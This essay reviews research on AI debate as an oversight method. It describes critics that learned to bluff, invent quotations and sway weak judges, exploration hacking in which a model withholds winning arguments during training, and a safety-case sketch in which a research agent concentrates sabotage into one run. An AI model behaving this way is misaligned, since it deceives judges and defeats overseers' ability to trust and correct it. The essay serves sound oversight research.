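If the critic always wins, the generator learns nothing, because correct and incorrect solutions both earn zero. The advantage of answering truthfully, *h* − *f* in the earlier calculation, is therefore also zero. Developers can detect this without knowing any correct answers, because they can see that the critic wins every time. A critic that wins somewhat too often is harder to detect, because the solutions might really be wrong that often.

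The word limits also restrict honest criticism, because explaining a subtle mistake to a weaker judge may take more than 150 words. A critic that runs out of space has an incentive to raise a simpler objection instead. Some pressure to bluff also remained under the limits. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable.

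Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their experiment therefore supports premise 5 for a game its designers had carefully balanced, but gives little reason to expect the premise to hold for debate in general.

Weakening the judge made bluffing more effective. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the generator's solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to the level achieved with the ordinary judge and no reply. The generator learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

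### Critics that learned spurious objections

A similar experiment produced better solutions and a worse judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic attacked once, and in another the generator could reply before the critic spoke again.

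With this judge, both versions produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, though less accurate ones than training on correct answers. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first, then called it incorrect in its last speech, when the generator could no longer reply.

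Solutions kept improving while the verdicts got worse because the training compared each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Improvement therefore depended on how much better correct solutions did than incorrect ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones, and a harsh critic cuts these figures to 40% and 10%. Correct solutions still have a 30-point advantage, but if 90% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 45%.

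Wells and colleagues suggest that a dishonest critic might be acceptable if developers only want the solutions, because users would never see the debate. But the same model normally writes both the critiques and the solutions, so teaching it to bluff as a critic also changes the model that answers users. Neither team measured whether the bluffing carried over to those answers.

They blame the spurious objections on the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no incentive to be honest. They propose penalising the critic if the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the game robust or merely lead to subtler tricks.

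The experiment is preliminary. Each curve came from a single training run, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones the judge rated highest. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 attacks on each solution and 20 replies to each attack. This let the researchers vary how strongly they selected for winning solutions, attacks or replies.

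On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weaker judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a reply to the critic improved accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic. On formal proofs, a critic also reduced the harm from selection, but adding a reply lowered accuracy.

Selecting the critic's strongest attacks made almost no difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, extra attacks helped mainly because the researchers could average the judge's scores over many of them. This is awkward for debate, because the original argument for it relies on critics getting better as they compete.

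The average hid differences between problems. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where it could calculate an example on which the program failed. On another problem, where even the strongest critic couldn't find such an example, selecting for stronger attacks made the results worse.

One published success is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack that convinced the judge contained a wrong calculation. A program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting from the middle, it gave 6, but the correct answer is 5. Two attacks used this case to test the program. The weaker one also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger one calculated 4 and presented this as a definitive counterexample, and the judge's estimate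 fell to zero.

Both calculations were wrong. The walk takes one step to reach an end and four more, on average, to reach the other, so the correct answer is 5. The judge was right that the program was faulty, but relied on a false calculation to decide this. A similar mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge solutions to them, so it had little to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn, both as a generator and as a critic.

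The amount the critic could write probably mattered as well. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as Kenton and colleagues allowed, and it spoke twice in the version with the clearest judge hacking. Speaking last can't explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

The judges also differed. Emotive language swayed Llama 3.1 8B but might not have swayed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When Wells and colleagues used Qwen as the judge, it also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly. Qwen could already assess the solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the critic did not clearly improve its accuracy. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only when it has knowledge the judge lacks.

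The findings of Kenton and colleagues and of Gould and colleagues are harder to reconcile. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic, one that did not learn, was no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train both sides together. Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic was enough. The length of training may explain the difference. A generator that trains on thousands of problems has time to discover a trick that a fixed critic never exposes. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions to one problem gives it far fewer chances to find such a trick, and nothing learned on that problem carries over to the next.

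Training can strengthen honest answers even when it teaches the critic dishonest habits. It seems to do so when the critic has something real to find, the judge can check it, and the rules keep the critic from winning by volume or force. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and all three experiments used tasks whose answers researchers could check.

### When debaters become much more capable

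Even a well-balanced game might fail as the debaters' lead in ability over the judge grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success at several oversight games changes with general ability. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games for every one it loses.

They estimated that a judge would pick the right side in 51.7% of debates when the debaters were rated 400 points above the judge. The equivalent success rates in their other three games, such as spotting hidden sabotage in a program, were between 9% and 14%. The debate estimate is barely better than chance, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games.

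It is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and each set of debates used 20 questions. None of the models had been trained to debate, and all date from early 2025 or earlier.

The trends behind the estimate are more encouraging. More capable models were generally better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge, presumably because their opponents improved too. Truth's advantage in these debates depended mostly on how good the judge was.

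Critics of debate expect this to change. They argue that a more capable debater is better at convincing people of anything. On a complicated question, such as whether an AI system is safe to run, a sufficiently capable debater might find both sides almost equally easy to defend, and the winner would then depend on something other than the truth.

They compare debate to a competitive market. If people consistently overestimate how much they will enjoy lollipops, competition makes lollipops cheap and plentiful, but people still buy too many. In the same way, competition between debaters produces the arguments that work best on the judge, even when they work because of the judge's mistakes.

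The critics add that a false claim can be short and attractive but take a textbook's worth of explanation to refute. The honest side then has to defend all of that explanation, while the other side can attack whichever part the judge is most likely to misunderstand.

One reply to this argument is that a debater that can convince people of anything when it speaks alone may still lose to an equally capable opponent. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, although the pressure in their experiments was mild. The reply holds only for false arguments that the judge would reject after hearing the best answer to them. If the judge would still accept some false arguments, greater ability only helps the dishonest side find them more reliably.

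Supporters can also avoid some of these cases. A judge could reject any proposal too complicated to follow and wait for a simpler one, though it would lose some good ideas. Developers could use several different critics, any of which might expose a deception, and tell the debaters as little as possible about the judge. But training debaters on a judge's verdicts teaches them about that judge, even if their instructions don't describe it.

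The objection about textbooks is weaker when the rules let debaters narrow the dispute, because the honest side then has to defend only one page in each debate. But it still has to be ready to defend every page, and the judge has to understand whichever one the opponent picks.

### What a safety case would need

These uncertainties matter to anyone who wants to use debate as evidence that an AI system is safe. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, for an AI agent that might sabotage the research it does, rests on four claims:

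1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available to them.
2. When both sides play that well, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Only claim 2 depends on truth being easier to defend. To support it, the developer would imagine a debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on each line. The developer would then have to show that this imaginary debate nearly always reaches the truth, and that the real, much shorter one nearly always gives the same answer.

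The exhaustive debate could go wrong if the judge makes systematic errors. It could also miss truths that people know only from long experience, such as which research project looks promising. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include cross-examination, so a debater might shift the meaning of a word, as in the iceberg puzzle. The short debate could differ from the exhaustive one if a debater uses an obfuscated argument, or if small errors in the inputs can change the conclusion.

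This assumption is more modest than the general claim that truth is easier to defend, because it leaves out value judgments and allows some wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates, including some on questions with known answers, but warn that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers.

Claim 1 needs evidence that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain winning arguments during training so that they are never reinforced. This would be hard to detect from the reward alone, because the reward would level off much as it does when a model has nothing more to learn. Buhl and colleagues list several possible tests, such as training the critic further while the generator stays fixed and checking whether the generator's reward falls, but they don't yet know how to get a reliable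 guarantee.

For claim 3, the company would continue debating the agent's answers and actions after deployment and training it on the verdicts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases of this kind start too late. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly try to justify a system after it is built.

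Claim 4 depends on where the agent works. In the sketch, it runs for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Another version of the model checks the paper through several debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes them all. Repeating the debate would not catch an argument that fools the judge every time.

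The agent's errors must also not be coordinated. Suppose it takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If the errors occur independently, fewer than one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. But an agent could concentrate its errors, making ten in every fifth run and none in the others, and still average 1%. Resetting the data centre makes this harder, although copies of the same model might choose the same run without communicating.
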